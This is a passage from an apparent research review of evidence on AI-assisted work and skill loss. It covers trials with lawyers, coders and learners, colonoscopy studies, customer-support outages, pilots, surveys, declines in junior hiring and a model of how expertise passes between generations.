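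The seniors' result is the best experimental evidence against the idea that experts who use AI soon lose their skill. The final test was to correct drafts, which lawyers who work with a drafting assistant do for much of the day, so the seniors may simply have had more practice. They also knew enough to tell good suggestions from bad, the kind of prior knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal thought firms needed.

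The test detected neither an average gain nor an average loss among juniors with the assistant compared with juniors without it. But only 24 juniors took the test, 17 with the assistant and 7 controls. With groups that small, a plain comparison of averages has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 SD either way, wide enough to hide a serious loss or a large gain.

Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole experiment. If busy or discouraged lawyers were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the remaining groups were no longer alike. Google paid for the experiment, supplied the assistant and employed six of the seven authors.

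Even so, the juniors improved most when they had the assistant and showed no clear improvement without it. A partner who saw only their assisted drafts would have thought they were learning fastest. "Young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence," Autor told Fortune (Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

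### Asking for answers or for explanations

Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what people ask the AI for. In the table, people who mostly took answers did worse than the control group or lost an early advantage, while those who sought hints or explanations did about as well as the control group or better.

| Experiment | Took answers | Sought hints or explanations | No AI | Who decided |
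|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trio quiz score (Shen and Tamkin) | 33% | 69% | 67% | Participants |
| Fraction problems solved, second experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 65% | 76% | 77% | Participants |
| Results after a week (Contractor and Reyes) | Early gain faded | Gain remained | Baseline | Participants |
| School mathematics exam (Bastani and colleagues) | 17% lower | No detectable loss | Baseline | Researchers |

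The Trio figures combine six patterns of use that Shen and Tamkin identified from screen recordings, each followed by between two and seven people. The seven engineers who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz. Four who let the AI write everything averaged 39%. Four who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors had the lowest average, 24%, and were also the slowest. But Shen and Tamkin sorted the patterns into high-scoring and low-scoring groups after seeing the quiz results, so the gap between 33% and 69% looks larger than it would have if they had chosen the groups beforehand.

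A more general problem with the first three rows is that the participants chose how to use the AI. People who ask for explanations may be keener or more able than people who ask for answers. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 37 of the people who had the assistant said they had not used it, and they solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% for the control group. Ignoring an assistant can hardly teach people more than not having one, so these 37 were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start. The first test showed no significant difference, but it had only three easy problems. Some of the advantage of those who asked for hints could have the same cause.

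Bastani and colleagues avoided the problem by deciding which pupils got the hint-giving tutor, so theirs is the strongest evidence in the table. Fan points out that even they controlled only which tool pupils used, not how hard they thought, since pupils can click through hints without thinking or study a full solution line by line. No experiment in Fan's review randomised how hard people thought.

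Withholding answers does not guarantee learning either. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback on their work. Students given direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as students given only prompts to reflect. Beginners often did not know what to do with the prompts. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI criticised their attempts, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation.

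In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to change how much help people took by deducting points for it. The 124 participants solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. In the middle 20 minutes, two of the three groups could ask a simulated assistant to reveal the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and asking for help reduced the score by 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The assistant was always right and never explained its answers.

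All three groups got faster between the first and last phases, neither of which allowed help. Correct placements per minute rose by 1.95 in the group that never had help, 1.66 in the group for which help was harder to get, and 1.32 in the group for which it was easy to get. We would expect this order if easy help hinders learning. But the evidence is weak, because the difference between 1.95 and 1.32 passes only a lenient statistical test and the groups ended up equally accurate.

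Within the experiment, people who spent longer on a puzzle before asking for help improved more. Once Wu and colleagues controlled for that time, the number of requests made no clear difference. Cruces and colleagues found something similar among the Argentine adults. People who used AI heavily tended to write a good reply to the boss whether or not they made much effort, but they tended to score much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard. People in both studies chose how much effort to make, so these results too may partly reflect differences between the people.

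Wu and colleagues also predicted each person's final speed from their speed in the middle phase. The predictions were too high for people who had taken help and too low for the rest. This supports the premise that output figures hide a loss, at least for logic puzzles. A manager who forecast unassisted performance from assisted output would overrate the people who had relied most on help.

The experiments also differ in their instructions and incentives, which could matter as much. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and entered them in a lottery in which better scores earned more tickets. Shen and Tamkin warned the engineers about the quiz but encouraged them to work as fast as they could, which is closer to an ordinary working day. Liu and colleagues paid people the same amount whatever they answered.

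The AI also took over different parts of the task. At Middlebury it did some of the writing, and students used the time to read and search, which helped them on a test of what they knew. In the fractions experiment, it did the calculation that the researchers were about to test. In the same firm, an analyst who lets AI format a report and reads more of the sources could therefore learn faster, while a colleague who lets it draw the conclusions could learn less. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

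### What short tests of individuals leave out

Four of the experiments (Trio, fractions and reading, the business email, and logic puzzles) tested people within about an hour of using AI. A gap of six percentage points after ten minutes with an assistant might disappear by the next morning, or it might grow with daily use. Liu and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. None of the researchers brought people back repeatedly to see how quickly they caught up, so the experiments provide no estimate of recovery time, to which the models of dependence were very sensitive.

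Riva and colleagues caution that a drop in performance right after the AI is removed may also reflect lost motivation. In a rough check using Liu and colleagues' figures, counting only the problems people attempted reduces the gap from 13 points to about 7 in reading, and from 6 to about 4 in the second fractions experiment, so giving up accounts for a good part of it. The rest could reflect weaker skill, or half-hearted attempts by people who had just lost a convenient tool and would earn nothing extra for a correct answer. An engineer trying to restore a payment system would have much stronger reasons to persist.

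The experiments also provide more evidence about learning a skill than about losing one. Apart from the senior patent lawyers, few participants were experts at the task, and nobody has randomly assigned experts to stop practising for a year. The evidence on professionals who worked with AI for months and then went without it is mainly observational, such as the data from the customer-support outages and a study of colonoscopy.

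The tools have also changed. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, Shen and Tamkin's assistant ran on GPT-4o, and the engineers had to ask it for each piece of code. Current coding agents can complete a whole task from one instruction. They make it easier to skip the steps a beginner learns from, so the earlier results may understate what happens to people who delegate everything. But a better model can also give better explanations, which would help people who ask for them.

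None of these trials randomised whole organisations. The participants mostly worked alone, on tasks that needed no colleague's knowledge, so the results don't show whether a team still knows whom to ask or why an old decision was made. Even in the patent firms, researchers randomised individual lawyers. A junior without the assistant could pick up ideas from a colleague who had it, and a junior with it could still learn from a senior partner who had trained years earlier. Both kinds of learning would make the difference between the groups smaller than the difference between a firm that had adopted AI throughout and one that had not. To measure the effect on firms, researchers would have to assign the tool to some firms and withhold it from others, and eleven firms would be too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

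## Workplaces observed before, during and after AI use

Unlike most of the experiments, field studies can follow people who have used a tool at work for months or years and then have to work without it. But researchers seldom control who gets the tool or when, so other workplace changes can look like effects of AI. Most of the studies also lack a record of how people performed before they had the tool, a similar group that never had it, or both.

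### Fewer growths found without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

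*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed an image-recognition system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

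In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done with the system off. This was a fall of six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to prompts become less motivated and less focused without them.

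The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison centres that went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed around the turn of the year could be responsible. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time. But the rise may exaggerate the extra work, because the count leaves out the screening colonoscopies that the doctors had stopped doing.

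The change in patients is harder to dismiss, because people from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for sex and for whether the patient was over 60, but they did not know why over a third of the patients had been referred. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some difference between the groups probably remained after the adjustment. She also points out that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many growths they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

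In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with the system on, still below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, doctors who had never used AI might have found them in only 22% of examinations. A device that added a fifth would then bring the rate to about 26%, close to what the centres recorded. The figures could therefore have arisen without anyone losing skill, or because the doctors had become less careful whether the system was on or off.

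Even if the doctors performed worse, they may not have lost skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish reviewers whose competence has deteriorated from those who defer to the machine and those who have stopped following the situation. Osmani questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Doctors might correct a careless habit within days of a warning, but they would need practice to restore a lost skill.

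### Colonoscopy after the AI was removed

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted polyps, a broader class of growths, that were at least 5 mm across, because doctors can record these without waiting for a laboratory report.

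| Doctors | What they looked for | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | Adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (alternating with AI days) |
| Norwegian, experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norwegian, less experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI. After it was removed, their rate was close to where it had started, once adjusted for which doctors did the examinations, though the unadjusted rate was higher. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. The Norwegian margin of error for the experienced doctors just excludes a lasting fall as large as the central Polish estimate, but that estimate is imprecise enough for the two results to be compatible.

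Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish fall may have been a temporary effect that wears off once doctors stop using AI. They can't confirm this from their own data, because their doctors did no unassisted examinations during the AI phase. There may have been no fall in Norway to recover from. The two studies also used different measures. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any extra misses were probably among less serious growths. A count restricted to polyps of 5 mm or more might not show such a change.

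The doctors also went through the three phases in a fixed order. On average, the less experienced group did the final phase about 17 months after the first, long enough to improve through ordinary practice. Some loss from using AI could have cancelled out any such improvement. Three of the seven doctors in this group contributed 25 or fewer examinations to the final phase, so the group's average mostly reflects the other four.

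*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to repeating the Polish conditions, because the hospital it studied installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. From 2021 to 2023, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept them up. This counts against the idea that experts get worse whenever they alternate between working with and without AI. But the study covered only one hospital, and the doctors' growing experience over the three years could again have hidden a loss of skill.

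The colonoscopy evidence therefore gives some reason to watch for a short-term drop in unassisted performance, but little reason to believe that the drop lasts. Assisted performance has been studied with a stronger design. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomised rollout in which 42 US veterans' facilities received an AI system and 97 others served as controls. Adenoma detection rose at the facilities with AI. The study compared colonoscopy with and without AI available, so it does not show how well the doctors who had AI would have done without it.

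### Customer support when the system went down

The best field evidence that workers can learn from AI comes from a large software company's customer-support staff, who answer technical questions by text chat. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) uses data on 5,172 of these agents. The company introduced an assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, that read the chat and suggested replies. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

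The company gave the assistant to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare each agent's progress with that of colleagues who did not have it yet. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, a rise of about 0.3 from roughly two. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Managers decided who received it first, which could have biased the comparison if they had favoured people who were about to improve anyway. But a small randomised pilot, in which 22 agents received the assistant, gave a similar estimate.

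New agents also became productive sooner. Without AI, they took eight to ten months to go from resolving 1.8 issues an hour to 2.5. Those who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a learning curve, because an agent who pastes in good suggestions will look skilled without learning anything.

Occasional software failures made it possible to distinguish learning from reliance on the assistant. When it stopped making suggestions, agents who had been using it still resolved more issues per hour than they had before they got it. The advantage was larger for agents who had used it longer, and especially for those who had followed its advice closely. If the agents had merely been relying on the tool, those who followed it most closely should have struggled most when it failed.

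This is stronger evidence of learning at work than the experiments provide, because the agents were doing their real jobs, had used the tool for longer and had the usual reasons to do well. They also did not choose when the outages happened. People who can choose when to work without AI might pick easy cases or days when they feel confident.

Agents improve with time in the job, and although the main estimates allow for this, experience could still account for some of the difference between agents with more and less exposure to the assistant. Agents who chose to follow the suggestions may also have been keener to learn. An outage may end before agents forget the phrases they had just been using, so these data provide little evidence of how they would manage after a month without the assistant.

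After the rollout, weaker agents began to write more like the stronger agents whose conversations had helped train the assistant. The assistant was therefore spreading institutional knowledge that had previously passed between colleagues slowly or not at all.

The quality of the best agents' conversations fell slightly with the assistant, as measured by how often they resolved the problem and by customer satisfaction. They still followed more of its suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if top agents contribute fewer answers of their own, later versions of the AI may be less effective on new problems. An organisation could improve its junior staff's skills while losing some of the expert answers it needs for later improvements, and a study of a few months would not detect this.

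The type of help the AI gave may explain why support agents kept some of their gains while the less experienced Norwegian doctors did not. A suggested reply contains a solution that an agent can read, remember and use with the next customer. A box drawn around a growth shows a doctor where it is but doesn't teach them how to find others.

### An accounting firm without its software

The closest case to a whole organisation losing capability involves conventional software, not a language model. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who researches information systems at Helsinki's Hanken School of Economics, studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system continuously for more than ten years. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that by the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

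The software handled fixed assets, such as vehicles and machinery, which a business keeps for years. An accountant spreads the cost of each asset over its useful life. If a client buys a van for €30,000 and expects to use it for five years, the simplest method is to record an expense of €6,000 each year. The work gets harder when the client buys the van in the middle of a year, sells it early or replaces its engine. Because the software did these calculations, accountants could produce correct books without working through the reasons for each entry.

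Rinta-Kahila and colleagues first described the case in 2018 and analysed it more fully in 2023 in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. The later paper explains the loss as a loop. As the accountants relied more on the software, they and the firm became complacent. They paid less attention to what the program was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked its results less carefully. The accountants' skill then declined, which gave them more reason to rely on the software.

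The loop involved managers as well as accountants. While the books were still correct, the firm had no obvious reason to pay for training in calculations that nobody did by hand. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that workers and managers may both fail to notice this kind of skill erosion. Their case supports the premise that a loss of knowledge doesn't show up in output figures, since the accountants stayed responsible for work they no longer fully understood.

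Over ten years, some of the original accountants would normally leave, and their replacements would learn the job with the software already in use. The firm may therefore have lost knowledge through both deskilling and never-skilling, which would make recovery harder.

The main weakness of this case study is that it covers one firm, with no comparable firm that kept doing the work by hand. No one tested the accountants before automation, so the researchers could show that staff had trouble with the work but not how far their performance had fallen. Like the factory restarts, the case became known because things went wrong, and firms that drop a program without difficulty attract little research.

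The comparison with language models is imperfect and could understate or overstate the risk. The accounting software did a narrow set of calculations, whereas a language model can also take over drafting, analysis and judgement, so more skills could be lost. But an accountant can ask a language model to explain an entry, which may not have been possible with the older program. A firm that loses one model can also often switch to another, so it may not have to return to unassisted work.

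### Which skills pilots lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades and still sometimes have to fly without it, so researchers can see which of their skills last. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

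The pilots who did worse on these mental tasks also tended to let their minds wander more while the automation was flying. Watching a machine do a task may therefore preserve skill only if the person keeps thinking about the task. An engineer who reads an AI's code and predicts what it will do could get useful practice, while one who approves it after a glance could get almost none. The study of pilots can't establish this for programming, and pilots whose minds wander may differ in other ways that explain their worse performance.

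Gan and Gan cite two other studies that found hand-flying skill also depends on practice. In simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected pilots fly an approach to landing by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

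This resembles the model of organisational forgetting fitted to shipyards and aircraft factories, in which recent output counts for more than older output. If the model also holds for office work, a firm can't assume that staff with twenty years' experience will keep their skill without practice. A review by Arthur and colleagues (1998), which Gan and Gan cite, found that unused skills fade faster for mental tasks and tasks requiring accuracy than for physical ones. Most of the work organisations now give to language models is mental.

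These simulator studies mostly compare different pilots rather than following the same pilots before and after automation. Pilots who get more hand-flying practice may also fly different routes or enjoy hand-flying more, and either could affect their scores. The studies provide better evidence of which skills are vulnerable than of how quickly they decline.

### Programmers who turn down unassisted work

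In its 2025 trial, METR randomly decided for each task whether experienced programmers could use AI, and found that they worked more slowly with it. In February 2026, METR reported that it had difficulty recruiting for a repeat of the trial with newer tools because some developers did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

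This biased the measurement of speed, because developers are most likely to hold back the tasks on which AI saves them the most time. The remaining tasks therefore understate its benefit. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, but considered its new estimate unreliable and decided to redesign the trial.

The refusals show a preference for working with AI, and perhaps some dependence on it, but they are not evidence of lost skill. Suppose a task takes a developer six hours alone and two hours with AI. A developer whose skill is unchanged has a strong reason to turn down the unassisted version, and so does one who has lost skill and now needs eight hours alone. To tell the two cases apart, METR would need to know how long the developer took on comparable unassisted tasks before and after adopting AI.

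A preference for working with AI can matter to an employer even if staff have lost no skill. Staff who dislike working without AI may put off difficult work during an outage. They will also seldom choose to practise without it, which could contribute to a loss of skill later.

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the coding output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries. Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

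The ban is better evidence of how disruptive a sudden withdrawal can be than of what people could still do alone. A quick recovery could mean that the programmers soon managed without ChatGPT, but Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a rise in the use of tools for getting round internet blocks, so many may have spent those two days restoring their access. ChatGPT had also been available for only four months, too short a time for much skill to fade.

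### Surveys of perceived skill loss

Surveys suggest that many people believe skills are declining or fear they will. In June 2026 the Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 70 senior executives, and half said critical skills were eroding in their organisations. *Is AI deskilling you?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the executives thought judgement and the ability to frame problems were among the skills fading fastest, and also among the most important. Only one company in ten had a plan to deal with this, and a third had never discussed it.

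*AI training may be weakening workers' human skills* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey by the training company General Assembly of 510 human-resources and training leaders at large companies in six countries. Of these leaders, 52% said AI use was degrading skills such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration. Lenharo describes a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

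These percentages can't be added together or compared, because the survey questions differed. The executives and training managers were judging other people's current skills, while the doctors and nurses were worried about losing their own, which they could reasonably be without having lost any.

About 70 executives responded to BCG's survey, so a figure of 50% would have a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points even if BCG had chosen them at random. BCG advises companies on managing their workforces and General Assembly sells training, so both have a commercial interest in the problem. This may affect the questions they ask and the results they publicise.

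The larger problem is that people judge their own skills poorly, and managers may have little other evidence. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The accounting case suggests that a whole firm can miss a decline in skill. But people who have read a lot about deskilling may also see it where it does not exist, or blame AI for weaknesses that were always there. Self-reports of skill loss could therefore be too high or too low, and the surveys don't show which.

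General Assembly's results suggest that many of the managers lacked better information. More than a third counted completed courses among their main measures of success, and 26% said that distinguishing course completion from competence was a major challenge. A manager in that position may have good reason to think staff argue less clearly than they used to, but can't tell by how much or whether AI is the cause.

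Riva and colleagues describe a survey of 666 people in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so they could not tell whether AI use had weakened people's thinking or people who already found critical thinking difficult had turned to AI more often.

Self-reports are more reliable about things people know directly, such as whether their company has a plan, how often they work without AI and which tasks they avoid doing alone. Researchers can also use them to decide what to test. If executives are most worried about judgement, a test of typing speed or factual recall would not address their concern.

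David Martin, who leads BCG's work on people and organisation, recommends that people spend a week without AI every quarter to prove they can still do the job just as well. A successful week would show that they can cope, but without a record of how well they worked before they had AI, it would not show whether they have lost anything.

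## Junior hiring and the passing on of expertise

A firm must eventually replace its staff, even if they all keep their skills, and the replacements have to start as beginners somewhere. If firms use AI for the tasks they used to give beginners, fewer people may get that start.

### How routine work pays for training

In law, finance and consulting, beginners learn judgement from experienced colleagues by doing routine tasks for them. A junior lawyer who checks hundreds of contracts sees which clauses the partner strikes out and which the partner accepts. Much of the partner's knowledge is tacit, so the junior couldn't learn it from a manual. In return for the time spent teaching, the partner gets the junior's routine work.

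Suppose a junior analyst costs a firm $80,000 a year in pay and $30,000 in senior colleagues' time, and does routine work worth $110,000. The firm breaks even while it trains a future senior. If AI can do the same work for $20,000 a year, employing the junior costs the firm $90,000 more.

The firm might accept that cost to secure a future senior. But once trained, the analyst can leave for a competitor that spent nothing on training and so can offer higher pay. Each firm therefore has a reason to stop training and hire seniors from the others, which works only while some of the others still train juniors. The junior could share the cost by accepting lower pay, but in this example even an unpaid junior would cost the firm $10,000 a year more than the AI.

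### "Borrowed expertise"

*Borrowed expertise* (July 2026), an essay from the American think tank Brookings, argues that today's productivity gains depend on people who developed their judgement before AI existed. They know what to ask a model, what a good answer looks like and where the model is likely to be wrong. According to the essay, firms are using up this expertise without replacing it, and will lack senior staff in 15 years because of the juniors they aren't hiring now.

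According to the essay, firms overlook the problem because training doesn't show in the finished work. A memo that a junior analyst writes with AI looks the same as one the analyst writes alone. Writing it alone takes longer, but it is how the analyst learns to spot a weak argument in a partner's draft ten years later.

The essay calls the result a coordination failure. If every firm in an industry stops hiring juniors, none of them will find seniors to recruit later, and no firm can fix this alone. But the essay also says that much senior expertise is specific to one firm's clients and history and can't be acquired from outside. This limits the first claim, because a competitor gains little by poaching someone whose knowledge is useful only at their present firm, so a far-sighted firm has good reason to keep training people in that kind of knowledge. The coordination failure applies to skills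 that transfer between firms, such as reading a balance sheet or arguing a case.

The essay also responds to the hope that AI will serve as a tutor. The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom found that pupils taught one to one did about two standard deviations better than pupils taught in groups, and some technologists expect AI to offer such teaching to everyone. The essay's author, a university professor, accepts that this is possible but says that students mostly ask AI for solutions rather than hints, and would switch to a competitor if a model refused to provide them.

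This reply is stronger for students than for employees. The experiments on learning with AI support the author's concern about people who only take answers, but pupils whose AI gave hints showed no detectable loss. A student can switch to a chatbot that just gives the answer, whereas an employer can choose the tool its juniors use and set rules for using it. New customer-support agents also learned faster with an assistant that was not designed as a tutor. The author regards such work as mostly finding answers that somebody already has, and doubts that the gains extend to cases nobody has seen before.

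### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, with 89 employed at the end for every 100 at the start, rather than 110.

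The 16% figure quoted in the Brookings essay and many other articles comes from an earlier version of the study, in which the researchers calculated the shortfall differently. On the present measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by about four percentage points in a year. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap comes from hiring rather than dismissals, because young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. They found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand Claude whole tasks. It did not fall in the same way where users mostly get help with work they still do themselves.

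Seyed Mahdi Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations, using résumés and job postings that cover 65 million workers at 280,000 firms. Brookings reports that firms that adopted generative AI sharply reduced junior hiring relative to firms that did not, while their senior employment hardly changed. This comparison is weakened by the fact that firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that already planned to run with fewer juniors may buy AI for that reason.

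In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. "They're not being hired in the first place," the researchers wrote of the missing workers, as Irwin and Brown report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). That total covers all ages, so it does not measure the loss of junior jobs. The researchers also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. If entry-level jobs normally made up 40 of every 100 postings, a drop of that size would leave about 37 to 39.

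Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used US administrative data to compare combinations of industry and state. In the fifth most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, although firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms.

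### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Around the same time, American interest rates began to rise (in March 2022), technology companies ended their rapid pandemic hiring, and many offices stayed partly remote. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these as explanations by comparing occupations that were similarly affected by them. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind employment of the same age group in the least exposed fifth.

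| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 | ±10 |
| All three | 8 | ±11 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap on this test, though its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and may not suit office work. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment to interest rates. Excluding technology firms changes the payroll result only slightly, so over-hiring in that industry is not the main cause either.

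Allowing for education changes the estimate the most. Occupations that need a degree are also the ones most exposed to AI, so it is hard to separate the two effects in the data. If something else has damaged the market for graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate, which allows for education, is closer to the truth. But language models are good at the written knowledge that universities teach, so allowing for education may also remove part of AI's own effect.

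The timing fits poorly with AI as the only cause. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs boomed relative to the least exposed in 2020 and has since fallen by about 30 percentage points from its peak. About 13 of those points reversed the boom. The other 17 came after November 2022 and took relative employment well below its earlier level. The Economist describes a study by two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, which found that job postings in exposed occupations had fallen as sharply for seniors as for juniors, and that the fall began before ChatGPT's release. This need not contradict the payroll records. When seniors stay in their jobs, firms can advertise fewer senior posts without employing fewer seniors, but beginners need a vacancy to get in.

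The size of the gap is also uncertain. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll sample. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was over 20 points in both. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. The payroll figure is therefore a better guide to banks and consultancies than to the whole economy.

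The most recent sceptical evidence, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. This weighs against a general jobs crisis for graduates. It is weaker evidence about training, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop is employed but is not learning to be an analyst.

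Fairlie and Wu found some link between unemployment and remote work, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cited by McKinsey, estimate that remote work accounts for much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment. They reason that novices are harder to train at a distance. If they are right, AI explains less of the shortage of jobs, but the concern about passing on expertise remains, because firms would be hiring fewer beginners where training had become difficult.

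### Learning from the wrong people

An economy could also lose expertise even if every beginner has a job. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) shows how this could happen, using a model in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each project needs one expert and a fixed set of routine tasks, which machines and novices share. Novices become exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for.

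In a hypothetical economy of 100 experts and 100 novices, each project needs one expert and five novices, so the 20 best experts employ all the novices. A new machine then takes over one novice's work on every project, and these experts let 20 novices go. The next five best experts, who could not previously afford to hire, take on four each. All 100 novices still have work, and the economy completes 25 projects instead of 20. But 20 novices now learn from weaker experts and will pass on what they learned.

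If each expert employs *n* novices, only the best 1/*n* of experts teach. In the long run, skill in the model follows a Pareto distribution, in which the share of experts above a given level *q* is proportional to q^(−θ), where θ is a constant. Skill then grows in each generation by a factor of

n^(1/θ)

If θ is 3, the number of experts above any given level falls to an eighth when that level is doubled. Growth per generation is 71% when each expert has five novices and 59% when each has four. The table shows output from when the machine arrives, excluding the machine's cost and any advantage it has over a novice at the task.

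| Generation | Output without the machine | Output with it |
|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 100 | 116 |
| First after | 171 | 184 |
| Second after | 292 | 292 |
| Third after | 500 | 464 |

In the model, novices would gain from staying with the best experts but can't pay for their places. They have no savings, and they can't borrow against their future earnings because a lender can't repossess a skill. The most they can offer is to work for nothing, and the machine has made their work less valuable. The best experts therefore automate tasks even when a place is worth more to the novice than the machine is to the expert.

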